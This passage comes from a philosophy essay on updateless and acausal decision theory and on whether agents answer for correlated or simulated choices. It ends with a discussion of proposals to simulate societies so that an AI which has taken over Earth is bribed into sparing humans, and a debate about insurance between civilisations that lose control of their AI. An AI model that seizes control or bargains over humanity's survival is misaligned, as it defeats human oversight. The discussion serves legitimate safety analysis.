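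A coin could have landed the other way, so you can describe the branch you are paying for, but the digit could not have been even. Paying looks good from the position you were in before you did the calculation, and if you had been quicker at arithmetic, you might never have been in that position. Demski thinks the mathematical version makes it even harder to keep paying week after week.

Demski and colleagues explain that such standpoints are unattractive because a reasoner who has hardly begun to think can have almost any beliefs about mathematics, and it would be absurd for her to be bound by them forever. They would like her to act, whenever it is advantageous, as though she had already learned the results of her later thinking, as in the first version of the biased coin. They haven't yet found a way to do this, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when someone learns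 something just by thinking.

If Omega might play this game with you, you also seem to have a reason not to look up digits of pi. Yudkowsky denies this. In his view, an updateless agent can learn whatever she likes, because she responds to what she learns in the way her earlier self would have wanted. That works if her earlier self had sensible wishes. But a driver in a game of chicken might fear that thinking about the other driver would persuade her to give way, and so resolve in advance never to swerve. If both drivers do this, they crash.

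### Updating on some things and not others

*Embedded Agency* points out that UDT only makes sense if your earlier self could foresee every situation. Nobody can do that, so in *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish learning which foreseen possibility is true from becoming aware of one you had never thought of. When you become aware of a new possibility, they propose that you revise your initial beliefs to include it and then re-evaluate your plan using those revised beliefs.

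Under this proposal you would still pay Omega, because you can think of both results of the toss and give each a probability of one half. But you wouldn't be bound by a childhood resolution to obey a religion if you had never imagined that the religion might be false. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a summary that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the general aim as allowing some changes in the probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

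This seems a clear improvement on judging everything from a standpoint of deep ignorance, but you still have to make the weekly payments, because by the hundredth week you already knew the coin could have landed heads. To stop paying, you would need to update on how the coin landed at some point, and it's hard to see why any particular week would be the right time to start.

### What the agent answers for

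If we judge policies, someone who pays Omega has lost $100 on tails and secured $10,000 on heads, and she can take credit for both outcomes. Someone who refuses is responsible for failing to secure the $10,000 on heads, whether or not anyone exists in that branch to miss it. If we judge acts, the first person has wasted $100 and the second has done nothing wrong. Since the money is her own, neither person can be accused of anything worse than imprudence on either view.

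The same is true of the hitchhiker in Carlsmith's version, where a machine replaces the driver. Someone who walks away from the cash machine without paying wrongs nobody, even if Soares is right that she should have paid. Cheating a human driver does wrong him, but ordinary morality already condemns that.

You can sometimes judge policies and still hold that people answer for what they cause. The driver stops because he detects that you're the sort of person who pays, so being that sort of person helps cause your rescue, and a causal theorist can give you credit for it. But she won't count the payment itself as a reason to credit you with the rescue, because the rescue was over by the time you paid. A policy theorist replies that you can't be someone who pays and then not pay.

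If we judge Twinky by her policy, she is responsible for its effects in every situation it covers, including its effect on whether the police ever bring her in. To hold her responsible for her clone's confession, we must also claim that the clone's answer depends on hers.

The choice matters much more when other people are harmed. Commenters on Nesov's post raised the stakes until Omega was asking for fifteen murders, in return for an enormous benefit to humanity if the coin had landed the other way. One said he would of course commit the murders. Another objected that anyone in this position is more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega. That is good practical advice, but it doesn't settle what to think if Omega is real.

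The killer may deserve credit if we judge her policy, because we then weigh the benefit on heads against the deaths on tails, but if we judge the act, she has killed fifteen people for nothing. She might argue that the victims also stood to gain and would have accepted the gamble before the toss, but nobody asked them, and she knew how the coin had landed when she killed them.

Ordinary blame seems to depend on the act rather than the policy behind it. A doctor who follows a sound rule has an excuse if a patient turns out to be an exception she couldn't have recognised. But if she knew the patient was an exception and followed the rule anyway, she can't defend herself by pointing to all the other patients the rule would have helped.

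Carlsmith's deterrence example is harder. Aliens will invade only if they predict that you wouldn't respond by pressing a button that destroys the world. You would much prefer freedom to enslavement, and enslavement to death. Being someone who would press the button may keep everyone free, and Carlsmith points out that people who control nuclear weapons face this kind of choice. But the policy calls for pressing the button only if the aliens invade anyway. By then deterrence has failed, and pressing it would kill everyone you were trying to protect. You might deserve credit for the policy while it worked, but that wouldn't excuse you for carrying it out.

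Blaming someone for her policy also requires that she was once in a position to choose it. A hitchhiker can think about the driver's offer while she is still in the desert, so we can fairly ask what she decided there. With the digit of pi, the policy of paying looks best only to someone who doesn't know the digit. A person who had known it since school never had the chance to choose a policy without knowing it, so it would be unreasonable to blame her for refusing to pay.

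## How similar the reasoning must be: the Genghis Khan case

Suppose a manager who learned about Genghis Khan at school is now deciding whether to ruin a small competitor by spreading lies about it. Genghis Khan may have reasoned about his rivals in much the way she reasons about hers, though she isn't a copy of him and he never tried to predict her. If she goes ahead, does she share responsibility for his conquests?

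### What changes when she counts the conquest

Let s be the chance that the same reasoning settles both choices, so that he conquers if she is ruthless and stays at home if she refrains. Otherwise her choice has nothing to do with his, and he conquers with chance q. If she leaves out what she knows about history, the chance of the conquest is

s + (1 − s)q if she is ruthless, and

(1 − s)q if she refrains.

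The difference is s for any value of q. For example, if s is 0.01 and q is 0.1, the conquest has a 10.9% chance if she is ruthless and a 9.9% chance if she refrains. If the conquest kills ten million people, her ruthlessness adds 100,000 expected deaths.

She knows that Genghis Khan did conquer, so for her the conquest is certain whichever she chooses. Her choice is evidence only about whether the same reasoning settled both his decision and hers. If she refrains, it didn't, because the same reasoning would have kept him at home. If she is ruthless, the chance that it did is 0.01 ÷ 0.109, or about 9%.

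Neither CDT nor EDT gives her a reason to spare her competitor for the sake of Genghis Khan's victims. Under CDT, she can't help people who died eight centuries ago, and under EDT, her evidence already includes their deaths. She seems to have some influence only if she chooses updatelessly.

Someone who pays Omega might say that this is no stranger than giving up $100 for the sake of a branch in which the coin landed heads. But Omega tells you that your answer would have decided what she did in that branch. Nobody has told the manager that her reasoning had anything to do with events in Mongolia, so the case for counting those deaths depends entirely on s.

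The calculation puts the chance that she and Genghis Khan acted on the same reasoning at 9% if she is ruthless and zero if she is kind to her competitor. Oddly, this means she could also clear her name by being kind. But being kind for that reason would be what Lewis called managing the news, because it would give her better evidence that she had no part in the deaths without changing how many people died.

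### Whether one per cent is believable

An extra 100,000 expected deaths would outweigh nearly anything else the manager could care about. On the policy view, she should apparently keep quiet even if spreading the lies would save 90,000 people today. Hardly anyone would accept that, so either the policy view is wrong or s is much less than 0.01.

Choosing a smaller value for s helps less than it might seem. If s is one in a million, the expected toll is still ten deaths, far more than most managers have at stake when they deal with a competitor. The toll falls below one death only when s is below one in ten million, and nobody can estimate s that precisely. So a policy theorist needs a reason to think that s is practically zero.

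In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the algorithm's output depends on the agent's beliefs, her map of what depends on what, and her observations. Twinky and her clone share all of these, whereas Genghis Khan and the manager share hardly any. For example, he had horsemen and rival clans, while she has read about him. Even if both ran the same algorithm, it could output "conquer" on his inputs and "refrain" on hers.

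Under Dai's revised rule, an agent chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. If the manager and Genghis Khan both ran that algorithm, the best mapping might well have him stay at home, but that wouldn't settle what she should do about her competitor. Her own act would matter to his victims only if the reasoning were too crude to treat the two situations differently. So I don't think the 100,000 deaths refute the policy view, because they enter the calculation only if both situations must get the same answer, and an agent who chooses a whole policy can give them different ones.

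This reply also has an awkward consequence. If choosing a policy includes choosing what to do in Genghis Khan's position, the manager may already have chosen to act as he did by thinking "In his place, I'd have done the same", even if she never harms anyone.

One forum commenter gave an example involving a good act. A child watches a firefighter rescue a woman from a fire and says that, with the same size and strength, they would do it too. The commenter suggested that the child's decision in a sense helps save the woman, though the child deserves almost none of the credit. The commenter later explained that the example was closer to a reductio ad absurdum than to a serious claim. Another commenter thought the similarity is no reason to credit the child. On that view, credit goes to the agent who makes the decision, or perhaps to the algorithm, but not to other agents who run a similar one.

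The second commenter seems right, and the same goes for blame. In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg's claim that there is no vicarious guilt, and adds that one person's blameworthiness can't rest directly on another's bad attitudes instead of her own. Many people would still blame someone for another person's free act if she brought it about. We can criticise a manager for admiring Genghis Khan, because that bad attitude is her own, but her admiration brought about nothing in the thirteenth century.

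### What one choice tells you about another

The manager might still think her choice is some evidence about people in general. Suppose she starts with no idea how often people with such opportunities are ruthless, and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. She watches n other people choose before making her own choice. If she is ruthless, her estimate of the chance that the next person will be ruthless is 1/(n + 3) higher than if she refrains. After 97 people the difference is one percentage point, and after ten million it is about one in ten million.

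If she has seen nobody, the difference is a third. So if she judged her policy from complete ignorance about people, she would count more than three million expected deaths from the conquest. The figure is this large because she is ignoring so much, and it would be the same for any other conqueror, however little he resembled her. Carlsmith's worry about which standpoint to choose is more pressing here than it was with Omega, because a fair coin has a probability of one half from almost any standpoint, while s has no value that holds so widely.

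A follower of FDT can disregard much of this evidence. A human tendency towards violence resembles the smoking lesion, since people would have it whatever the manager's algorithm returned. But the tendency is hard to separate from the algorithm in practice, because the way people reason may be part of what makes them ruthless.

### The same method with different aims

It isn't even clear that s should be positive. Suppose the manager and Genghis Khan both work out carefully what will best serve their aims and then do it. Genghis Khan goes to war because he wants an empire and has the cavalry to win one. The manager wants a quiet life and expects that her lies would be discovered, so she doesn't tell them. Her restraint and his conquests then come from the same method, and if she had been more impulsive, she would have reasoned less like him.

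A shared method can therefore be a poor guide to whether two people act alike. They also don't need the same aims to act alike. In Carlsmith's example, you and a copy of you who wants paperclips could both decide to cooperate.

People can share both method and aims and still be better off acting differently. *Acausal trade* describes a game with twenty players who cannot communicate and don't know who the others are. If exactly one of them asks for a billion dollars, that player gets it, and otherwise nobody gets anything. If they all reason alike and none of them uses chance, either all twenty ask or nobody does, and the money is lost. The best rule for all of them to follow is to ask with a chance of one in twenty. The chance that exactly one player asks is then

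20 × (1/20) × (19/20)^19,

or about 38%. When this works, the winner and the nineteen losers have all followed the same reasoning, though only one of them asked.

For the manager's choice to correlate with Genghis Khan's, the two would need to share something more specific than a method, such as the attitude that it's fine to hurt people whenever you benefit from it. They could well share that attitude, since plenty of people seem to have it. But it is as much a value as it is reasoning, and people acquire it from their temperament, their upbringing and the company they keep. The more these causes explain the similarity between the two, the less of it is left for a shared algorithm to explain.

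### Sparing a murderer

In late 2010, a reader in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 5*, a thread about Yudkowsky's fan fiction, suggested that saving a murderer might acausally result in more murders in the past. Another reader said that this made no sense in ordinary English and asked for a translation. Someone answered that if you save a murderer, you are the sort of person who saves murderers. Past murderers who judged you correctly would therefore have had less to fear.

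This connection depends on what the murderers believed about you, and they needn't have reasoned like you. The sceptical reader saw nothing acausal in it. An earlier state of the world, which includes your mind, explains both what the murderers expected and what you later do, just as it explains why threats and promises can be credible. The sceptic compared this to a switch that sounds a buzzer and turns on a light three seconds later. The light doesn't cause the buzzer, and it would be odd to say that it does so acausally.

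One defender replied that you can explain a decision by what came before it, but reasoning that way while making the decision leads to contradictions. Another, who claimed to be sceptical on most such questions, said only that the acausal wording is shorter because it leaves out the earlier times and states, and wasn't sure this justified the effort of learning it. The original sceptic thought that was fair.

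The shorter wording may be harmless when we are deciding what to do, but we need the longer one to assign blame, because it shows when somebody could have done something. Suppose would-be murderers know only the average rate at which their country's fifty governors grant pardons. Suppose also that there would be 100 more murders a year if all fifty were known to pardon everyone than if none pardoned anyone, and that the effect is proportional. One governor's known leniency then adds two murders a year, which are ordinary effects of her reputation. She may be answerable for them if she could have foreseen them and let people go on expecting pardons, but by the time a murderer asks her for a pardon, those murders have already happened.

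A second governor might be just as lenient without anyone suspecting it. She signs the same pardon, and it has no connection with any earlier murder. If the pardon itself made the first governor responsible, the second would be equally responsible, which is hard to believe.

Murders committed before either governor was born are more like the Genghis Khan case. No one then could have had beliefs about her, though they could have had beliefs about how people generally treat murderers. One participant tried to explain the connection by supposing that her decision is spread over the whole history of the species, during which the genes and traditions behind her moral intuitions took shape. A tradition of mercy could have influenced both her and the murderers, but it would then be a common cause of their expectations and her decision, and by Leslie's rule you can never ensure the causes of your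 own behaviour. If she refuses the pardon, she breaks with the tradition but does not change what people who relied on it long ago expected.

### Weak influence over very many agents

One participant in the same argument found only one practical use for this way of thinking. If an excuse for putting off work seems good enough now, it will probably seem about as good in fifteen minutes, so it is better to start now. The same participant thought that significant acausal connections between different people were "pretty much claptrap", and it is true that few people will ever be as similar to you as you will be in fifteen minutes.

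But a very weak connection could still matter if it held with enough people. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from the idea in modern physics that we probably live in a very large universe or multiverse. If so, some inhabitants of other civilisations may make decisions in a way that is similar enough to ours. If we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account, even though we will never meet. This is usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

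The manager's influence over Genghis Khan disappears when she updates on what he did. But she has no such information about distant civilisations, so an ordinary follower of EDT can take the correlation with them seriously.

A simple example shows how the correlation would have to work. Suppose there are two kinds of agent, who want different things, and N others of each kind besides you. Each agent can produce one unit of what she wants herself, or compromise and produce 0.8 units of what each kind wants. If you compromise, your own aim loses 0.2 units. Suppose that your compromising also raises the chance that each agent of the other kind compromises by s, and the chance that each agent of your own kind does so by t. Your aim then gains

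0.8sN − 0.2tN − 0.2.

The middle term accounts for what agents who share your aim also give up when they compromise. If s and t are both one in a million, compromise is worthwhile once N exceeds about 333,000, which would be a tiny number in a large universe. So a weak connection is not an objection by itself.

The ratio of s to t, which reflects how quickly your influence fades as people become less like you, matters much more than how weak that influence is. Compromise cannot benefit your aim unless s is more than a quarter of t, however many agents there are. If agents who want what you want are ten times as closely correlated with you as the others, your side gives away more than it gets back. At that ratio, with a trillion agents of each kind and t at one in a million, your aim would lose about 120,000 units.

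Defenders of ECL describe this fading in several ways. Some start with near-twins in a prisoner's dilemma and extend the argument to less similar cases, without settling on one decision theory. Others rely on what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that rational thinkers who consider the same problem will reach the same correct answer. If so, the thinkers need to share only their rationality, and influence wouldn't fade at all with differences in values or upbringing. In the example, s would equal t. But Lewis and Carlsmith reached opposite conclusions about a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, and it would be rash to say that either of them can't reason. Thinkers in distant civilisations presumably disagree in the same way.

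*Acausal trade* mentions a more modest account by Gary Drescher, whose "acausal subjunctive morality" requires agents to be identical or similar, so that each can reasonably guess what the other will do from her own behaviour. This suggests that influence fades gradually as your behaviour becomes a worse guide to the other agent's, but it does not specify how quickly.

A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* uses a much stricter test, taking ECL to cover only agents who are "decision-entangled" with you, meaning those you can prove will cooperate if you do. *Acausal normalcy* discusses agents who write out arguments about each other that in effect confirm themselves, which avoids the endless regress of each simulating the other. That might work for two agents who can analyse each other's reasoning in detail. But most people couldn't prove such a thing even about their relatives, and Genghis Khan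 couldn't have proved it about the manager. If the connection requires proof, ordinary people have hardly any acausal influence, and adding it up over many agents won't change that.

*Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?* describes two agents with different goals, too far apart for either to check that the other exists, and finds no reason for either to think the other is similar enough to cooperate with. If each could check that the other had kept its side of the bargain, calling the arrangement acausal would be misleading.

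Agents with different goals can still decide in similar ways, as Carlsmith's paperclip example shows. ECL depends on such agents, because those who already want what you want have nothing to trade with you. On Earth, values and ways of deciding seem to go together to some extent, because people who grow up in the same place tend to pick up both there. I know of no good way to estimate how far this holds elsewhere, and the example depends entirely on it.

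A comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* considers how large numbers affect risk. Someone who dislikes risk might hesitate to give up a certain benefit for an uncertain one. But if your choice is correlated with the choices of very many agents, the good and bad luck should mostly average out, making the total fairly predictable. The comment adds that this can't remove all the risk, because similar agents are likely to make similar mistakes. If you are wrong about which beings are conscious, for example, so are most of those agents, and adding more of them multiplies the mistake instead of averaging it out. You would have to work out the total separately for each way you might all be wrong, and then combine the results.

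The comment also discusses cluelessness, which means being too uncertain about an act's consequences to say whether they are good or bad on balance. If you think acausal influence is possible, and you are clueless about what your act would achieve if such influence exists, you should probably be clueless about the act altogether. The manager has this problem if she tries to count every distant civilisation, because her kindness might correlate with kindness elsewhere or with a reluctance to stand up to tyrants.

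Another commenter applies the argument to everyday risks. Suppose a motorcycle ride carries a one-in-a-million chance of death, and ten million people will choose as you do. If you choose to ride, you expect ten people to die. People like this argument when it makes a single vote seem worthwhile, but the commenter points out that it seems to apply everywhere and would make us monstrously responsible for very small things. The commenter finds this suspicious but can't say what is wrong with the argument.

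Part of the answer is that the benefits multiply too. If the ride is worth the risk for one person, ten million similar rides are worth ten million similar risks. Counting the others changes the decision only if their choices affect one another, as with votes and prison sentences, or if the stakes differ greatly between people, as they do for the manager and Genghis Khan. The ten deaths are still bad, but each rider who died had decided for themselves that the ride was worth the risk.

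## Whether a modelled world holds anything to answer for

The motorcyclists who die in that argument are real people, even if you never meet them, but a modelled world may have nobody in it. Twinky can't be blamed for what happens in such a world unless something there depends on her choice and things can go well or badly for someone in it.

Whether you can decide what happens to the people in a model is a separate question from whether those people are real. A novelist who writes a massacre decides who dies, but nobody gets hurt. A historian who models the wars of Genghis Khan is thinking about people who really suffered, but nothing she decides now can affect them.

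### Which way the dependence runs

You can imagine, in as much detail as you like, a woman on a distant planet who is deciding whether to poison a well, and you can picture her doing it or walking away. If such a woman exists, your picture has no effect on her. At best, if you know a lot about her, your picture depends on what she is like.

Her act can depend on your choice only if something on her planet runs your reasoning or predicts it. She might be your copy, or she might have worked out what you would do in her place and resolved to do the same. When a predictor models you, any control this creates is yours rather than the predictor's, because the forecast depends on how you reason.

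In Newcomb's problem, how much the prediction depends on your reasoning varies with the predictor's method. Neal describes predictors who sort people into categories. Such a predictor might have only a town's library lending records, or everyone's bowling scores, and still be right 80% of the time. She would have made the same prediction about you however you reasoned today. Neal thinks that if you knew exactly what connected your choice with her records, you would see that you should take both boxes, and that not knowing the connection doesn't change what you should do. A lending record also doesn't contain anyone who could suffer.

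A predictor might instead prove what you will do. If you are a computer program and she has your code, she may be able to prove, without running it, that it takes one box, much as she could prove that a program that only multiplies even numbers will never print a 7. Her conclusion then depends on your reasoning as closely as any prediction could, since no valid proof would exist if the program took both boxes. But the proof is a series of logical steps and does not contain a person.

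It is unclear whether anyone could predict a mind as complicated as a person's without creating experiences in the model. In the comments on Matolcsi's (2024) essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested predicting minds by methods that create no "observer moments", meaning moments of experience, so that nobody in the model could suffer. Matolcsi wasn't sure that such methods could predict a complex agent accurately.

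Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy requires a simulation because a person's choice may depend on whether she happens to recall a certain memory, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Scott Aaronson makes a similar argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). You could base your choice on whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. Aaronson thinks a predictor who could reliably foresee such a choice would have to know so much about you that she would have another copy of you.

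This is convincing for people who might really choose that way. But someone who settled on one box years ago and won't reconsider is easy to predict, so Soares's Omicron wouldn't need to copy her. The steadier your reasoning is, then, the weaker the case that a model of it contains anybody.

Quantum physics also rules out copying a person's exact state without disturbing it. Neal guesses that a rougher simulation could still be conscious and quite like the person, though simulations of some people would often choose differently from the originals. A program on a digital computer is easy to duplicate exactly, but he isn't sure that two identical runs of a conscious program would make two conscious beings. If they make only one, a cruelty in both runs may have only one victim.

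### If you are the simulation

Neal first argued in his 2006 paper *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that you may be the predictor's simulation, and so may cause her to fill the box. By Carlsmith's figures, taking one box is worth $499,500 more to a causal theorist who thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser. Neal's newer paper shows that this difference is the same however accurate the predictor is. Taking one box is still better whenever the chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

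A causal theorist who lives in a model can therefore have effects outside it, and she can answer for them while still holding that people answer only for what they cause. The separate effects also add up to the whole difference. If both versions of you take one box, the simulation causes a gain of $1,000,000 and the original causes a loss of $1,000. The total is $999,000, which is how much better off the original is than if both had taken two boxes.

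The argument still depends on the simulation caring what the original gets. Neal thinks indifference would be bizarre and perhaps incoherent. He says that who you are changes from minute to minute, so a person who cared only about her present self wouldn't care about her own future either.

That reply seems too quick, because you will remember tomorrow what you thought today, but the original will never remember anything the simulation thought. The 2006 paper has a better suggestion, that you may have been planning to give the money to charity. A simulation can want a charity to have a million dollars without caring about the original.

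Neal's simulation is a conscious being, and the predictor presumably switches it off soon after it chooses, which looks like a serious harm. But she does so whether it takes one box or two, so neither the simulation nor the original can be responsible for that harm through their choice of boxes. The predictor can be responsible, and so perhaps can a participant who agreed to take part knowing how the predictor worked. If the predictor instead let the simulation live on in comfort whenever it took one box, its survival would depend on its own choice and, if Carlsmith is right about control, partly on the original's choice too.

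### Formal results and their limits

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explore how far this argument extends by asking when a causal decision theorist who thinks she may be a simulation can accept the policy that would have looked best in advance.

One of their predictors is right only 75% of the time. She tosses a coin, and on tails she simulates you and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. On heads she fills it or leaves it empty at random. In advance, the policy of taking one box has an expected payoff of $750,000, and taking both has one of $251,000. Philosophers disagree about what probability you should give to being the simulation. It is a quarter if you still give heads and tails a half each, and a third if you count the expected number of instances of you. Both figures are far above the threshold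 of 1 in 1,001, so the causal theorist takes one box.

A harder example has twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and faces the choice twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

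1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, for each choice, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and did what most of them did, except one time in six, when she did the opposite. Two choices require six simulations, so on this model Dorothea gives herself only a one in seven chance of being the real Dorothea rather than a simulation.

Her best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which earns her about 2.19 on average. A causal theorist who has these beliefs and expects to follow that policy has no reason to depart from it. Cooper and colleagues prove that this holds for best policies in general, provided the dependence has a definite rate of change at every point. If the dependence is only continuous, they can still approximate it with more and more simulations, and get as close to a best policy as they like.

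However, the best policy isn't the only one that passes. If Dorothea is certain she will defect, she has no reason to change that either. The same is true if she expects to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst possible policy and earns her about 1.68. Thinking that she may be a simulation allows a causal theorist to follow the best policy but doesn't require her to.

The method can fail when the dependence has jumps. For example, a predictor might reward people who are certain to take one box and give nothing to anyone with the slightest chance of taking two. Cooper and colleagues prove that for at least one problem with a jump, no acceptable beliefs about who you are will lead a causal theorist to the best policy. They count your beliefs as acceptable if you take seriously the chance of being any exact copy of you that might exist and give no weight to being in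 a situation that cannot arise. The proof also requires each choice in a series to be randomised afresh.

Every simulation in these models cares about Dorothea's payoff, so the results don't help with Carlsmith's selfish twins. The results also don't establish whether there is anyone to harm, since Theodora is a drugged woman who reasons rather like her sister and may not be simulating anybody. We can't use Dorothea's chance of being a simulation to count the minds in Theodora's head, because adding a fourth simulation each time, which Theodora ignores, raises that chance from six in seven to eight in nine without changing Theodora's behaviour.

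### Harm in a branch that did not happen

Suppose a stranger's life, not $10,000, had been at stake in Omega's game. On heads, Omega would have left the stranger to drown if she expected you to refuse to pay on tails. The coin lands tails, and you refuse. What would have happened on heads depends on how you reason, because Omega would have been predicting your reasoning, but it isn't obvious that anyone has drowned.

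Some philosophers, including Lewis, have held that every possible world exists. If so, a stranger did drown, and she was as real as the people in your street. But there is also a world where someone just like you paid and the stranger lived, and it exists whatever you do. You therefore can't change the total number of drownings, only whether you are one of the people who refused. A defender could reply that your algorithm has only one possible answer, so no world contains an exact copy of you who paid. The total would then depend on your choice, but only for agents as rigidly determined as Carlsmith's twins.

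Some supporters of updateless choice hold another view, that all the worlds exist but carry different weights. One proposal gives more weight to worlds that a shorter computer program could produce. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, and physics determines the weights. If Omega tossed a quantum coin, it landed heads in a branch with half the weight. She let the stranger drown in that branch, so the harm counts, at half weight.

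If a branch has half the weight, it is hard to say what that half means for blame. A stranger who drowns in that branch drowns completely, whatever its weight. And if the weight only measures how much you care about the branch, you could reduce your blame by caring less, though caring less doesn't excuse anyone who harms people in this world.

The third view is that the heads branch is only a device for deciding which policy to adopt, so nobody actually drowned. Anthony DiGiovanni takes something like this position in the comments on Matolcsi's essay. He cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to act as though he cared about worlds that don't exist.

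Wei Dai was puzzled about why someone who cares only about the real world would ever want to restrict the choices of their later self, who knows more about which world is real. DiGiovanni answered that the two selves have different incentives, like the hitchhiker before and after her rescue. Dai no longer fully endorses the updateless theory he proposed, though he still prefers it to any other specific theory he knows.

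DiGiovanni's answer seems good enough, and the third view is the most natural one for blame. Someone who blames you for a drowning should be able to say who drowned. If nobody did, she can say at most that you are the kind of person who would have let a stranger run that risk to save $100. That may be a fair criticism of your character, but it doesn't make you answerable for a death.

### Insurance between civilisations

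Matolcsi's essay applies the argument about simulations to AI. He imagines that people one day build a superintelligent AI that shares their aims and go on to control a large part of the universe. He proposes that they use a little of it to simulate societies on the verge of building such an AI. Whenever an AI with other aims takes over a simulated society and leaves the humans alone, the people running the simulation reward it with ten real planets. An AI that really has taken over the Earth can't tell whether it is in a simulation, so it has a reason to give up one planet for a good chance of ten.

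Matolcsi would prefer the simulated humans to be unconscious or played by outsiders, so that the test harms nobody even if the AI kills them all. Killing them would still show what the AI was willing to do.

In the comments, Greenblatt and Soares set most of the simulations aside and argued about a kind of mutual insurance. Each civilisation, human or alien, that kept control of its AI would spend about a millionth of its resources on what the AIs that defeated other civilisations wanted. In return, those AIs would spare the people they defeated. The two sides could not communicate, so the survivors would have to work out what the lost civilisations and their AIs were like, and the AIs would have to work out that the survivors would keep their side of the deal.

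If a fraction x of equally rich members lose control, each member that loses control gets (1 − x)/x millionths of a civilisation's resources. Greenblatt takes Soares to think that x is about 85%, which gives about 0.18 millionths. Greenblatt and Matolcsi both suggest that an AI would give up no more than about a hundred-millionth of what it could otherwise have by sparing humanity, so the amount offered would be over seventeen times what is needed.

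Greenblatt's case depends on what the members know when they decide to join. If each thinks it has a 50% chance of losing control, but could learn with more thought whether the true chance is close to zero or close to one, each would want to make the deal before finding out. Soares compared this to sharing a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt replied that you might want to join at age ten, before taking up smoking.

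Soares's main worry is that the failures may be highly correlated. A 15% chance of survival could mean that 15 in every 100 civilisations like ours survive. It could also mean a 15% chance that the problem is easy and nearly all of them survive, and an 85% chance that it is hard and almost none do. On the second reading, there are plenty of resources for helping when hardly any civilisation needs help, and almost none when nearly all do.

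Greenblatt agrees that the failures are probably correlated, but he expects more than one civilisation in a thousand to survive even if the problem turns out to be hard, which he thinks would be enough. If exactly one in a thousand survived, a premium of a millionth would give each lost civilisation about a billionth, a tenth of the suggested price. To meet that price, the survivors would have to pay about one part in 100,000. That is still very little, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether a survival rate of one in a thousand is realistic.

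The share of worlds that survive might be far smaller if we count only survivors who are nearly the same people as the victims. Soares considers quantum branches in which the same population succeeds. If success needed 75 lucky coincidences, each as likely as a coin landing heads, about one branch in 38 billion trillion would succeed. By his reckoning, the survivors couldn't buy the others a single star even if they spent everything they had, and he guesses that the real proportion is smaller still. Matolcsi replied that if luck mattered so little, a year of Soares's work on AI safety would hardly matter either. Soares accepts that luck several decades ago could have made much more difference, since different people would have been born. But survivors who branched off that early would have far more lost populations to rescue.

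Soares also thinks a capable civilisation could find better bargains. If a few of its own rogues could launch an AI too early, it could work out what that AI would want and make it an offer directly. Distant survivors might need fewer resources to simulate the dead than to bargain with their killers. He distrusts an offer that is good only for those who haven't thought hard about their own chances, and compares it to a contract that is void if you read the fine print. Greenblatt replied that nobody has to be fooled, because the members could all look equally capable when they join. Another commenter said that a surviving civilisation's AI would be the one handing over resources, and its reasoning needn't depend on how capable its makers were.

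Soares had thought that rescuers would have to spread what they offered over so many imaginary civilisations that the real ones would get almost nothing. Matolcsi later persuaded him that they could look for real civilisations nearby that were about to lose control. Soares still expected any rescue to come from aliens in our own universe rather than from our surviving relatives.

Nobody in the argument has evidence about how strongly such failures are correlated. Greenblatt is right that a rescue that takes very few resources can work even when few civilisations survive. But civilisations that face the same technical problem may well make the same mistakes, so it would be rash to count on one in a thousand surviving.

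### Who would deserve the credit

Suppose that we lose control of our AI, and it spares us because survivors elsewhere pay it to. Suppose also that many of us had sincerely intended to do the same for others. Matolcsi thinks our decision would have helped save us, because the survivors' decision to pay is correlated with ours. Soares replied by comparing us to a child who watches a firefighter. Matolcsi answered that the comparison is fair if the rescuers branched off from us long ago, but not if they are genetic copies of people alive today.

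Closer copies would make the correlation stronger, but only the rescuers would have given anything up. They would also have done so after learning that they were safe, much as someone pays Omega after the coin has landed. We would only have intended to make such a sacrifice, without ever having to.

Dai doubts that people today can commit their future selves to a payment. He compares such a commitment to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he is ever rich. Matolcsi replies that an adult might well keep such a vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. If that is right and we survive, the people who commit to the payment now will have helped cause it, and they can take some of the credit in the ordinary way.

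If we don't survive, the vow causes nothing in the worlds that rescue us. The survivors there may have checked that we would have done the same in their place and refused to help anyone who wouldn't, so our rescue could still depend on what we were like. That would give them a reason to choose us, but they would be the ones who saved us.

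## From influence to blame and credit

Suppose Carlsmith and Leslie are right about influence, so our decisions can help determine what distant rescuers do, and Twinky's can help determine what her clone does. It still wouldn't follow that Twinky deserves blame for the clone's confession.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that an agent can be blamed only if she had enough control over what she did and knew enough about it. Blaming her for an outcome also requires a connection between her and the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* cites Carolina Sartorio's principle that someone who is responsible for an act is also responsible for what it causes, provided that she knew, or should have known, enough about the likely results.

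Twinky might meet these conditions for her clone's confession. So might a woman in Newcomb's problem who takes both boxes when the million would have gone to a hospital, or a man who refuses to pay Omega after the coin lands tails. In the man's case, had the coin landed heads, Omega would have let a stranger drown if she expected him to refuse on tails.

### Control and knowledge

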